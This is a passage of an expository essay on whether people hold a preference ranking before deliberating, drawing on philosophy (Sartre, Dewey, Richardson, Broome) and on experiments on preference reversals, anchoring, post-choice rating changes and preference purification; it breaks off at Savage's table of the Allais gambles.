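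Henry Richardson developed this idea into a method. In his account, people reason about an end by specifying it. They add detail about what it requires, when, how and for whom, so that anything that meets the detailed version also meets the original. The student, who wants to be a loyal son, could specify that end as being at home while his mother is in danger, or as making sure that a relative looks after her while he fights for the country she lives in. He could also specify "defend France" so that work for the local Resistance counts. He looks for versions of his ends that fit together and that he can accept on reflection.

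The regress objection is that this only postpones the problem. To judge whether one end is worth having, a person needs a second end, and a third to judge the second. The chain has to stop at an end that nobody reasons about, and this end would be the prior standard that the argument for a ranking requires.

Richardson replies that people can justify ends by how well they fit with one another, so justification doesn't need a fixed starting point. In *Ends in deliberation*, a chapter of a 1994 book, he argues that nothing in the concept of an end prevents people from deliberating about ends, and he treats motivation separately. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* extends the method to ultimate ends, first with Aristotle's ethics and then with Kant's, to show that the method doesn't depend on Aristotle's view of the ultimate end.

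Dewey's reply is similar but concedes more. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to span it is narrow at one end and she has poor balance, so she decides that the lake isn't worth the trip. She has revised her goal, but only because she already wanted to avoid injury. Dewey accepts that deliberation always comes up against "the brute act of holding something dear". He adds that a person may question on one occasion what she takes for granted on another.

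This concession doesn't show that a ranking exists before deliberation. Every deliberation may need some fixed point, but that doesn't mean they all share the same one. Taking one concern for granted is also much less than ranking all the options. Richardson's own standard, fit, exists before the student starts to think, but it isn't a ranking either, because one coherent set of ends could have him stay and another could have him leave. A critic could say that he will settle on whichever set matches the weights he had all along, but the critic would need evidence of those weights other than the choice they are supposed to explain.

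### Are preferences what people reason from?

The argument for a prior ranking also assumes that people compare options by what they want. Sometimes they plainly do. Baker, in *The Verdictive Organization of Desire*, notes that deliberation often begins with the question "What do I want to do?", which he takes to be about which desire is strongest. Sartre's student similarly thought he should follow his feelings, and stay with his mother if he loved her enough to give up everything else for her.

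Sartre answered that the student could not measure his love for his mother in advance. Only staying with her would show that he loved her enough to stay, so he couldn't use the strength of his love to decide. This goes too far, since the student could look at what he had already given up for her. But those sacrifices were probably much smaller, and they may not show what he would do now. Baker argues that a person's answer to what he wants most helps determine how strong his desires are. If so, the student's judgment that he loves his mother more helps make it true, and his deliberation partly produces the ranking it relies on.

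Philip Pettit has argued, though, that desires usually stay in the background of deliberation. Someone deciding whether to help a neighbour thinks about what the neighbour needs, and rarely about her own desire to help. In *Preference, Deliberation and Satisfaction* (2006), he starts from Amartya Sen's point that satisfying a preference revealed by choice need not make the person better off. On Pettit's view, people form preferences between options by considering the options' properties. The student, for example, forms a preference between staying and leaving by considering his mother's loneliness and the chance that he will never reach England.

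These properties influence the student only because he already cares about them, as a defender of the prior ranking could point out. But to rank his options, he also needs to give the properties weights, and nothing about backgrounded desires shows that he had those weights before he deliberated.

John Broome asks in *Reasoning with preferences?* (2006) whether people can reason their way to the preferences that rationality requires. Suppose someone prefers a to b and b to c but has no preference between a and c. She might notice that rationality requires her to prefer a to c, but she could believe this without acquiring the preference. Or she might reason directly from her first two preferences to the third, much as people reason from one belief to another without thinking about their own minds. One difficulty is how she would express the preferences to herself. "It is raining" expresses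 a belief, but "I prefer a to b" only reports a preference. Broome later corrects his account of reasoning in *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, in response to criticism from Jonathan Dancy and others.

*A Broomean Model of Rationality and Reasoning* puts Broome's approach into mathematical form. Reasoning in this model means following rules that add new attitudes to the ones a person already has. The model separates three kinds of rational requirement:

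- A closedness requirement tells someone who has certain attitudes to have a further one. For example, someone who prefers a to b and b to c must prefer a to c.
- A completeness requirement tells her to have at least one of several attitudes, such as a preference for a, a preference for b, or indifference between them.
- A consistency requirement tells her not to combine certain attitudes, such as a preference for a over b and a preference for b over a.

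The model's main result is that reasoning can satisfy closedness requirements but not, in general, the other two kinds. Suppose the student prefers staying to a job in another French city, and prefers that job to volunteering for the German army. He can reason to a preference for staying over volunteering. But if no chain of preferences connects staying with joining the Free French, the rule can't produce a preference between them. Reasoning makes cycles worse. If he prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, the rule adds a preference for a over c, which directly contradicts his preference for c over a, and no rule removes any preference.

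This result could support either side. If all deliberation follows such rules, it can't produce a complete ranking from an incomplete one, so anyone who ends with a complete ranking must have started with it or acquired it some other way. But Dewey and Richardson describe deliberation as more than following such rules. When the student imagines his mother's life without him, or works out what loyalty requires, he gains new attitudes from something other than his existing preferences, and he may lose old ones. The result is therefore a reason to study how people imagine and reinterpret their options, not to think they had a ranking from the start.

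### What can a description made afterwards predict?

The economist James Buchanan also thought that the ranking comes last. In *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982), he was replying to the idea that an all-knowing planner could use everyone's utility function to reproduce the results of a market. He denied that people have such functions before they choose. After a series of choices, an economist can describe a person "as if" she had maximised some function, but these functions are "generated in the choosing process", so the planner could not know them in advance.

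Rizzo explains that Buchanan, unlike Samuelson, treats the consumer as having a mind and as learning and developing until she reaches a decision. Economists often say they "recover" a utility function from choices, as though it had been hidden. Rizzo finds the word misleading because he thinks they construct the function.

Buchanan also argues that people do not know what they will choose until they enter the market, and that an all-knowing planner therefore could not know either, unless people lack free will. This doesn't follow, since a friend can often tell what someone will order before that person has opened the menu. The argument supports only the narrower conclusion that the planner could not predict a choice by consulting a finished utility function. The planner might still predict it by knowing how the person deliberates. For Sartre's student, the planner would want to know whom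 he asks for advice. Sartre remarked that a student who goes to a priest has already chosen which priest to ask, and knows roughly what he will hear.

A function that describes only past choices predicts nothing until we assume that preferences are stable. Suppose the student chooses to leave when he could also have stayed or distributed leaflets. His choice fits two of the six possible rankings without ties, one with staying second and the other with leaflets second. If the border closes the next day, so he can no longer leave, the two rankings predict different choices even if his preferences haven't changed. A longer record of choices would rule out more rankings, but only if his preferences stayed the same throughout.

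In a 1979 essay that Rizzo quotes, Buchanan claims that people maximise nothing that remains "stable for more than the logical moment of analysis". If this were always true, a record of choices would be useless for prediction. The claim seems too strong for grocery shopping, such as the meat purchases that Burton and Young found consistent with stable preferences. Rizzo allows that assuming preferences already exist may be good enough for repetitive or familiar choices. He thinks the assumption fails for choices such as picking a medical treatment or writing a living will, where people often have no preference until they have to give one. Sartre's student faces a choice of this kind, and it can't be observed repeatedly.

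Critics may also call Buchanan's theory empty, because if preferences exist only at the moment of choice, "people choose what they prefer" can never be false. Rizzo replies that the statement isn't a tautology if it refers to a process in which someone moves from indecision to a decision. He is right about the meaning of the words, but the theory is testable only if it predicts which kinds of deliberation lead to which choices. It might predict, for example, that the student is more likely to stay if he pictures his mother alone for an hour. Researchers can test such predictions in experiments without assuming that he had a ranking beforehand.

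### When a money pump requires coherence

The stamp collector, whose cyclic preferences turn her into a "money pump", loses money only because she trades, so her case doesn't show that people need a coherent ranking from the start. Suppose the student prefers staying to leaflets, leaflets to leaving, and leaving to staying. As long as he only thinks about these options, nobody can exploit him. But if he pays a guide to take him over the Pyrenees, cancels, and then pays again, he loses money. This gives him a reason to sort out his preferences before he acts on them, or at least to avoid expensive commitments until he has.

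The money-pump argument seems to require that people can deliberate without coherent preferences. It is meant to persuade people with cyclic preferences to give one of them up. If deliberation required a coherent ranking, these people could not act on the argument.

The argument also supports completeness less strongly than it supports transitivity. Suppose the student has a place on a safe boat to England and has no preference between taking it and staying with his mother. He gives up the place and stays. Then someone offers him a place on a riskier boat. He has no preference between this and staying either, so he accepts. He now has something clearly worse than what he started with, though he never chose against his preferences.

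He can avoid this without filling the gap in his ranking if he never accepts an option worse than one he has already turned down. Once he has turned down the safe boat, he refuses the riskier one. He needs a good memory to follow this rule, and it makes his choices depend on his past. A student who had never had a place on the safe boat could take the riskier one without breaking the rule.

This policy can make a person with an incomplete ranking look like someone with a complete one. The student who stays and then refuses the riskier boat behaves as if he ranked staying first, the safe boat second and the riskier boat third. Another student with the same attitudes might refuse to exchange his place on the safe boat for anything else, as if he ranked the safe boat first. Each student's choices fit a preference ordering, but the orderings differ, and neither student had his ordering until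 he made his first choice.

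## Experiments on preferences before and after a choice

Sartre's student could choose only once, but in a laboratory psychologists can ask the same person a question in two forms, or ask about the same goods before and after a choice, and compare the answers. A person who answers from an existing ranking should give the same ranking however the question is asked. Psychologists call this requirement procedure invariance.

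### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people about pairs of bets with almost equal expected values. In one pair, the "P bet" gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the "$ bet" gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Based on earlier work, Lichtenstein and Slovic expected people to attend mostly to the chances when choosing a bet and mostly to the prize when naming a price for it.

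In their first experiment, 173 male students imagined playing the bets. They picked one from each pair, did other work for about an hour, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. For the six pairs that Lichtenstein and Slovic report, the answers divided like this:

| | Higher price for the P bet | Higher price for the $ bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
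| Chose the $ bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

After choosing the P bet, the students put a higher price on the $ bet 83% of the time, but after choosing the $ bet, they put a higher price on the P bet only 6% of the time. Indifference doesn't explain these reversals, because students who chose the P bet rated the strength of their preference at about 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), whether or not they went on to reverse it.

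Careless errors are harder to exclude. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which a student truly prefers the P bet with probability p, and slips reverse the true order with one fixed probability in choices and another in prices. If a and b are the shares in the top row of the table and c and d those in the bottom row, the model implies that

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The right-hand side is about 0.29, but p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, so no value of p fits. When p is close to 1/2, random errors should produce the two kinds of reversal about equally often, but here one kind was nearly 14 times as common as the other. The model assumes the same p and error rates for all the students. A more flexible model of noise might fit the data, but it would have to explain why most of the errors go in the same direction.

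A second experiment asked for buying prices instead of selling prices, and the reversals fell to about half of the cases in which people chose the P bet. Across its 49 pairs of bets, people chose the P bet 73% of the time when the $ bet had the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the P bet did. The losses made no such difference to the prices, which depended on how much larger the $ bet's prize was. That difference in prizes had almost no correlation with the choices.

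In the third experiment, 14 men played for real money, up to $8. They made every choice and named every price three times, and before each final answer the experimenter reminded them of their first two and invited them to reconsider. Six reversed at every opportunity and five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic also released part of an interview with one of these men, who had chosen a P bet over a $ bet three times in a row but priced the P bet at 400 points each time and the $ bet at 500, 650 and 550. His choices should have wavered if his preference had been changing from moment to moment. He seems instead to have had one steady order for choosing and another for pricing.

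This made him a candidate for a money pump. He could buy the $ bet for 550 points, swap it for the P bet he liked better, sell that for 400, and end up 150 points poorer with no bet. The experimenters pressed 11 of the men to remove their inconsistencies. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about the money pump. Two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt. Another subject said the $ bet's worth changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

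### Attempts to remove the reversals

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, because students with a few dollars at stake may not be typical gamblers. In one pair, the P bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The $ bet gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets had an expected value of 9 chips, and each chip was worth 25 cents. The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the P bet put a higher price on the $ bet.

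The economists David Grether and Charles Plott saw that preference reversals threatened more than expected utility theory, because people who order the same bets differently in different tasks may not be maximising anything. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) reports their experiments, which were "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They started from 13 possible objections, including that people might behave oddly for psychologists. They paid for performance, let people say they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the tasks, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals remained. Reversals also remained, though sometimes at a lower rate, when other economists raised the payoffs or put the money on the desk in front of the subject.

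Cox and Grether had more success with markets, which reduced the number of preference reversals in their 1996 experiments (Collins and James, 2015). Slovic writes in *The Construction of Preference* that the settings that eliminated reversals combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

The falling rate of reversals has two possible explanations. The gamblers may have had a fixed ranking of the bets and needed practice to express it in prices, in which case their preferences were unknown, or at least badly reported. Or they may have learned that inconsistency costs money and adjusted one answer to match the other, as the men in the interviews did. The result fits both explanations because people can become consistent without learning anything about what they want.

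### Does the method of asking create the preference?

A reversal could come from choices that form a cycle or from prices that disagree with choices. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these in 1990 by adding a sum of money to each pair of bets. Suppose someone chooses the P bet over the $ bet but prices the P bet at $3 and the $ bet at $9. The experimenter now offers her $6 in place of each bet:

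- If she takes the $ bet over $6, and $6 over the P bet, her choices form a cycle.
- If she takes $6 over both bets, her choices are consistent and she has overpriced the $ bet.
- If she takes both bets over $6, she has underpriced the P bet.
- If she takes the P bet over $6, and $6 over the $ bet, she has mispriced both.

Only 10% of the reversals involved a cycle, and overpricing of the $ bet accounted for nearly two thirds. So the choices usually fitted one ranking and the prices another, and an analyst with only one of the two would have found no inconsistency.

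Slovic explains the overpricing by compatibility, the idea that a feature of an option counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Someone naming a price in dollars starts from the dollar prize and adjusts it down for the odds, usually not far enough. When the experimenters replaced cash prizes with rewards such as a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Compatibility also predicts reversals where there is no risk. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

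Choices, like prices, depend on how people are asked, so they can't be assumed to show the real ranking. In one problem, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that saved fewer lives at a lower cost per life. Other people did a matching task, in which they saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Judging by their figures, only 4% of them would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. When choosing, people seem to favour the option they can best justify, here the one that saves more lives, while matching makes them work out a rate of exchange between lives and money.

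From results like these, Slovic infers that people often construct a preference while answering the question. He opens with a joke about three umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic sides with the third. The evidence against the second umpire's view is good, at least for bets, because people who knew their ranking as they know the multiplication table would not give two different rankings. The first umpire's view is harder to dismiss, because a person could have a ranking and report it badly under every method, just as two faulty thermometers can disagree about a real temperature. We can check a thermometer against something more reliable, but nobody has found a neutral way of asking about preferences that would allow the same check.

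Reversals therefore support the view that people construct preferences when asked, although incomplete rankings may explain part of the effect. Gaps in the bettors' rankings alone would not explain why they filled them one way when choosing and the other way when pricing, so the method of asking must also matter. Slovic limits his claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as gambles, jobs or surgery. These experiments give no evidence that people construct their preference for $10 over $5.

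### Arbitrary prices and orderly answers

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports an experiment that asked everyone in the same way but varied a number unrelated to the goods. The researchers showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Students said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. Either answer could commit them to a real purchase. The fifth of students with the highest numbers would pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and nearly all valued the better wine above the ordinary one.

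To explain this, Ariely and colleagues suppose that people have a range of acceptable prices instead of a single one. A student whose number ends in 25 might have a range of $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and $10 to $50 for the rare one, so at $25 she might accept or refuse either bottle. If she happens to accept the ordinary bottle at $25, she will also accept the rare one at that price, and she will then name maximum prices above $25 for both. If she refuses the ordinary bottle, she will name a maximum price below $25 for it.

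So her preference between the wine and the money is incomplete until her first answer fills the gap, and constructed from then on.

The students may not have known what the products were worth and may have taken the number as a hint, so Ariely and colleagues switched to an unpleasant noise, which has no market price and which people can sample in full. They played a 30-second scream through headphones to 132 people, mostly students. They then asked some if they would hear it again for 10 cents and others if they would for 50 cents, and did not ask the rest. Over nine trials, everyone named the smallest payment they would accept for 10, 30 or 60 seconds of the noise. The people first asked about 50 cents wanted 60 cents on average, and those first asked about 10 cents wanted 40. Both groups wanted more when the noise was longer, with overall averages of 28, 49 and 66 cents for the three durations.

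The two groups' asking prices did not converge over the nine trials. If each person had a fixed but unknown price for the noise, experience should have moved their asking price towards it. One weakness is that people who ask for more money hear the noise less often, so those whose prices needed the most correction had the least experience of it. The 50-cent group heard the noise 2.8 times on average, and the 10-cent group heard it 4.5 times.

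In another experiment, 90 students priced noises of 100, 300 and 600 seconds, some in rising order and some in falling order. Those who priced the longest noise first wanted $5.16 to listen to it, while those who priced it last wanted $7.15. The students seem to have partly guessed their first price, then adjusted later prices up or down from it. They also ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off. Their starting number affected their prices but not this ranking. They apparently knew how unpleasant the noise was but had no settled view of how much money would make up for it.

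Varying the order of the starting numbers also tests whether people treat them as information. Forty-four students priced three different noises after hearing offers of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising or falling order. By the third noise everyone had heard the same three offers, so students who treated the offers as information should have reached the same price in either order. But those who started at 10 cents wanted 45 cents, and those who started at 90 cents wanted 63. The first number had more influence than the latest one, although it had come with a different noise.

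Trading did not remove the effect of the starting number. In a version with 53 students, groups of six to eight bid against one another for the chance to be paid for listening. The bids within each group converged, but the average payment per noise was 59 cents in groups that had started at $1 and 8 cents in groups that had started at 10 cents. The effect also appeared without money. In another version, 59 people traded minutes of noise against a drink of vinegar mixed with Gatorade. They would tolerate 82 seconds of noise on average if the first question had mentioned one minute, and 162 seconds if it had mentioned three.

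These results bear on tests such as GARP. As Ariely and colleagues point out, someone who remembers her earlier choices and accepts transitivity will never violate it, even if her first choice was arbitrary. Her record will pass the test, and the recovered utility function will predict her next purchase well. We should expect consistent answers both from a person who had a ranking all along and from one who made it up at the first question and stuck to it. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary the first question at random between people, because a longer record of one person's choices would only show more of the same consistency.

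### Weaker anchoring in later studies

Psychologists call the arbitrary starting number an anchor. Later studies of anchored prices have mostly found smaller effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the manipulation and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries, according to a passage the blogger Collins quotes in *Replicating anchoring effects*. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) write in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* that results are inconsistent for preferences but robust for classic anchoring tasks, such as estimating an unknown quantity.

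Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies from 24 articles. They measured each effect by the correlation between the anchor and the price people named. In the social security experiment, this correlation had ranged from 0.32 to 0.52 across the six products. Across the 53 studies, the overall correlation was moderate and smaller than in the early studies. Paying people for accurate answers made no clear difference.

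Anchors that were not random had larger effects in this analysis, perhaps partly because people learn from them. A shopper who hears what another buyer supposedly paid learns something about the product, and she may raise her own price for that reason rather than because she is constructing a preference. Some of what looks like construction in this literature could therefore be learning. Random anchors don't carry such information, so their effects are better evidence for construction, though they tend to be weaker.

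The later studies make it less likely that most prices are as arbitrary as the keyboard's. But if even a minority of people fill gaps in this way, an analyst who can't tell who they are can't infer from consistent choices that a person had a prior ranking.

### How a fixed preference can seem to follow a choice

Researchers have also tested whether choosing changes what people want afterwards. In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), Jack Brehm had 225 female students rate household products and then choose one of two as a gift. When they rated the products again, they rated the chosen one higher on average and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation was that people felt cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having given up something attractive, and reduced it by persuading themselves that the rejected product wasn't so good.

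Chen and Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that this design would produce apparent change even if nobody's preferences changed, because ratings are noisy and a choice gives extra information about what the person liked from the start.

Suppose a student gives a lamp and a radio the same first rating, although one of them is really worth 2 points more to her. We don't know which. If she chooses by the logistic rule with β = 1, she picks the better product 88% of the time. Her second ratings will on average reflect the true values, so the chosen product will be 2 points ahead in 88% of cases and 2 points behind in 12%. The expected gap is

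0.88 × 2 − 0.12 × 2 ≈ 1.5

The choice only showed which of the two products she had liked better all along, but the chosen one seems to have gained 1.5 points on the rejected one because their first ratings were equal. The same apparent gain occurs for any true difference D. If P(D) is the chance of choosing the lamp when it is worth D more than the radio, the expected gap is the average of D × (2P(D) − 1). Whenever people are more likely than not to choose what they prefer, both factors have the same sign and the product is positive.

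The solution is to add a control group that rates the products twice before choosing. Their choice can't have affected either rating, but it still shows which product they liked better, so the same calculation gives them a gap of 1.5. A larger gap among people who rate, choose and then rate again is evidence that their preferences really changed. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (2021), combined 43 studies whose designs avoid the artefact, with about 2,200 participants. They found a moderate average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, clearly above zero.

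Choosing therefore seems to alter preferences, though Brehm's own data could not have shown this. Average ratings can't show whether choosing changed an existing preference or constructed a new one, because people have to give each product a number on a rating scale even if they could not rank the two.

### Changes during deliberation

If people justify their choices after making them, their preferences should start to shift only once the choice is over, whereas the shift should start before the choice is made if, as Dewey thought, people work out their preferences in order to choose. Simon and colleagues (2008) list among the established findings of research on preference construction that preferences change while people are deciding, and that they can be uncertain and inconsistent.

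In *Hard Decisions Shape the Neural Coding of Preferences* (2019), Voigt and colleagues used a brain scanner and an eye tracker to study when preferences change. Brain activity during hard decisions, and the time people spent looking at each option, predicted how their ratings would change later. This suggests that the revision was already under way before they chose. But the evidence is correlational, and Chen and Risen's point applies here too. People may look longer at an option they liked better all along, and their second rating may simply correct a first one that was too low. Ruling this out requires the same kind of control as in studies of whether preferences change.

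In *Choosing What We Like vs Liking What We Choose* (2020), Lee and Daunizeau propose that people form more precise estimates of the options' values while they think about a difficult choice. If so, ratings should change most when people were unsure of them at the start, and the paper reports this result. Dissonance theory would not obviously predict it. The explanation fits a preference that people already have but don't fully know better than one they construct while choosing, since an estimate can become more precise only if there is something to estimate. However, people with gaps in their preferences would likely also be unsure at the start, and filling those gaps would produce the same pattern.

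To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter could randomly vary what people think about while they deliberate, for example by having half of them imagine using the lamp first. If people are estimating a fixed value, both groups should give similar ratings once they have thought for long enough. If thinking produces the value, their ratings could stay different, as they did in the groups with different anchors.

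### Does practice settle preferences?

Practice seems to make people more consistent. In the experiment with three offers, half the students were first offered 10 cents, and 55% of them accepted. The other half were first offered 90 cents, and 73% accepted, a difference small enough to be chance. By the third offer, 41% accepted 10 cents and 82% accepted 90 cents. The students had acquired a price to compare offers with, but that price still depended on the first offer they heard, so practice had stabilised an arbitrary value.

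Hoeffler and Ariely, in *Constructing Stable Preferences* (1999), found that making choices, particularly effortful ones, helped stabilize people's preferences. For example, a person who has had to give up comfort for a lower price several times has some idea of how much comfort is worth to her.

Amir and Levav qualified this in *Choice Construction Versus Preference Construction* (2008). They used decoys, options that are clearly worse than one of their rivals but not the other. Suppose a shopper is choosing between a cheap flat and a spacious one, and the agent adds a third that is slightly smaller and more expensive than the spacious one. The spacious flat is now clearly better than another option, which gives her an easy reason to choose it. People who practised on sets like this became consistent in them, but their preferences carried over poorly once the decoy changed or disappeared.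 They had learned how to choose from that kind of set without deciding how much of one attribute they would give up for another. People who practised without a decoy had to make that trade-off, and their later choices were more stable across different sets.

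## Is there a true ranking beneath inconsistent choices?

In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who had just received a coffee mug would sell it for a median price of $7.12, but students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups could go home with either a mug or the money, so they faced the same options. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) use this experiment to ask what it would mean for one of the prices to be a mistake.

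Many economists treat such inconsistencies as errors around a settled ranking. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the attempt to recover the ranking by removing the errors "preference purification". Purification is easy to justify for some purchases. Households often fail to choose the cheapest energy tariff, and we can safely call that a mistake, because the energy is the same and they would rather pay less. We can rank tariffs by price whatever the customer thinks of them, but we have no similar way to rank a mug against $5.

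### Preferences that experience or information would bring out

Charles Plott, whose experiments with Grether had failed to eliminate preference reversals, later argued that people have stable preferences but need to discover them. He named this the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to the hypothesis, biases can affect people's choices in unfamiliar tasks, but with enough practice and enough at stake, people arrive at considered choices that reflect their underlying preferences.

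If Plott is right, practice should bring people to the same ranking wherever they start. The experiments with unpleasant noises count against this, because neither repetition nor bidding removed the effect of the starting number. Plott could reply that people needed more practice, but unless he says how much would be enough, a failure to converge can't refute him.

In the 1970s the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher Richard Brandt looked instead at the preferences people would have if they thought better, even if they never do. Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Brandt asked which desires would survive if the person repeatedly and vividly brought the relevant facts to mind. For example, a woman might refuse to live near dogs because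 one bit her as a child. Her aversion isn't an informed preference if going over the facts about dogs would remove it.

An informed preference can exist before anyone forms it, much as sugar is soluble before it touches water. So Harsanyi and Brandt can accept that people have no finished ranking in their heads, but they still need there to be a single answer to what someone would prefer if informed. If the woman would come to like dogs after reading the statistics first, but not after meeting a bite victim first, she has no single informed preference, because the result depends on the order in which she learns the facts.

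### Keeping only the comparisons that no choice contradicts

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond revealed preference*, try to avoid assumptions about hidden rankings. By their criterion, x is better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available. The analyst decides which features of a situation, such as the order of a menu, are irrelevant to the person's welfare, and checks whether her choices stay the same when those features vary.

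Suppose a worker orders snacks a week ahead, sometimes just after lunch and sometimes in the late afternoon, when she is hungrier. She always orders the first available item on one of these lists:

after lunch: apple, large chocolate bar, small chocolate bar, crackers

late afternoon: large chocolate bar, small chocolate bar, apple, crackers

She never orders crackers when anything else is available, or the small bar when she could have the large one, so the criterion ranks the large bar above the small one and everything above the crackers. But it can't rank the apple against either bar, because she prefers the apple after lunch and the bars later. The ranking is therefore incomplete, and it passes the small-improvement test because making the bar larger improves the bar without making it better than the apple.

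However, the worker may have a definite preference at each time of day, and the gap in her preferences may appear only because the criterion combines the two. Infante and colleagues describe a real experiment in which Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen let workers choose free snacks for the following week. Workers who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks, even when the delivery time was the same.

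Under weak assumptions, the criterion never produces a cycle. Bernheim adds in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that it doesn't require assumptions about people's underlying objectives, which may be impossible to verify. But observing the worker in more situations can only remove comparisons between these snacks. If she accidentally orders crackers just once when the apple is available, the criterion no longer ranks the apple above the crackers.

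Bernheim and Rangel accept that their criterion leaves some options unranked and suggest ways to refine it, such as discarding choices people made when something impaired their attention or reasoning. An analyst who thinks hunger impairs the worker's judgment would discard her afternoon orders and rank the apple first. Another might think that people who have just eaten can't imagine being hungry, discard the orders she made after lunch, and rank the large bar first. Both would get a complete ranking. Her orders can't show which analyst is right, because behaviour alone can't separate errors from aims.

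### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues doubt that removing people's errors would leave a complete ranking at all. One of their main targets is the work of Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who recommend "nudging" people towards the choices they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. In Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example, a cafeteria director knows that the display affects what customers choose, and wants to arrange the food in their interests. The critique has five steps:

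1. Purification treats a choice as an error if it depends on something irrelevant, such as the display, and the customer would have chosen differently with perfect reasoning.
2. The purified preferences can't also depend on the display, or the director couldn't use them to decide how to arrange the food.
3. These preferences are the customer's own judgments, so nothing outside the customer, such as a list of prices, guarantees that they are consistent.
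4. Purification therefore assumes that each customer has a way of reasoning that would produce complete and consistent preferences if ordinary psychology didn't interfere. Infante and colleagues call this an "inner rational agent" inside a psychological shell.
5. Nobody has shown that people can reason in this way, or that reasoning without errors produces a complete ranking.

To support the last step, they imagine a customer, Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is like Joe, but he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory that holds all published information. He knows exactly how the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Suppose these facts don't settle which is better overall. He still feels Joe's inclination to take whichever is more prominent, and he breaks no principle of sound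 reasoning by following it. So his choices can depend on the display just as Joe's do.

Infante and colleagues don't think a rational person must have complete preferences, but they point out that such a requirement wouldn't help the director anyway. If SuperReasoner had to fill the gap, he might do so arbitrarily, and a preference he made up would not have been hidden in Joe.

The thought experiment assumes that the facts leave cake and fruit unranked, which someone who believes in a hidden ranking would deny. So it shows that perfect reasoning doesn't guarantee a ranking, but not that Joe lacks one. Still, anyone who wants to recover Joe's ranking needs a reason to think it exists.

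Some psychologists distinguish slow, deliberate thinking from fast, automatic thinking, and a defender of purification could identify the inner agent with the slow kind. Infante and colleagues reply that deliberate thinking evolved later and seems mainly to help when automatic thinking runs into difficulty. We have no obvious reason to expect it to rank everything on its own.

After Hausman commented on the critique, Infante and colleagues acknowledged in *On the Econ within* that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. He defines a preference as a judgment that takes account of everything the person considers relevant, and he denies that sound reasoning always makes such judgments complete.

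Another reply, in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, distinguishes procedural rationality, which is roughly about how people reason, from structural rationality, which is roughly about whether their attitudes fit together. If purified preferences only have to be structurally rational, purification doesn't require an inner agent who reasons perfectly. This answers the fourth step of the critique, but the director still can't use it to decide how to arrange the food, because Joe's preferences would be coherent whether he always preferred cake or always preferred fruit.

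Infante and colleagues don't object to building a consistent model of someone for practical purposes. For example, a doctor may have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers were inconsistent. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker propose using the answers to estimate how the patient distorts probabilities, and then removing the distortion. Infante and colleagues think the doctor could reasonably do this without claiming that the patient already had the resulting preferences. They compare this to an economist assigning one address to a person with two homes because the model allows only one.

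### Two ways to correct the same choices

The statistician Leonard Savage, who developed his own version of expected utility theory, broke one of its axioms when he first considered a problem from Allais. The problem involves two choices, one between gambles 1 and 2 and one between gambles 3 and 4. Savage later rewrote the gambles as prizes for a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
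|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

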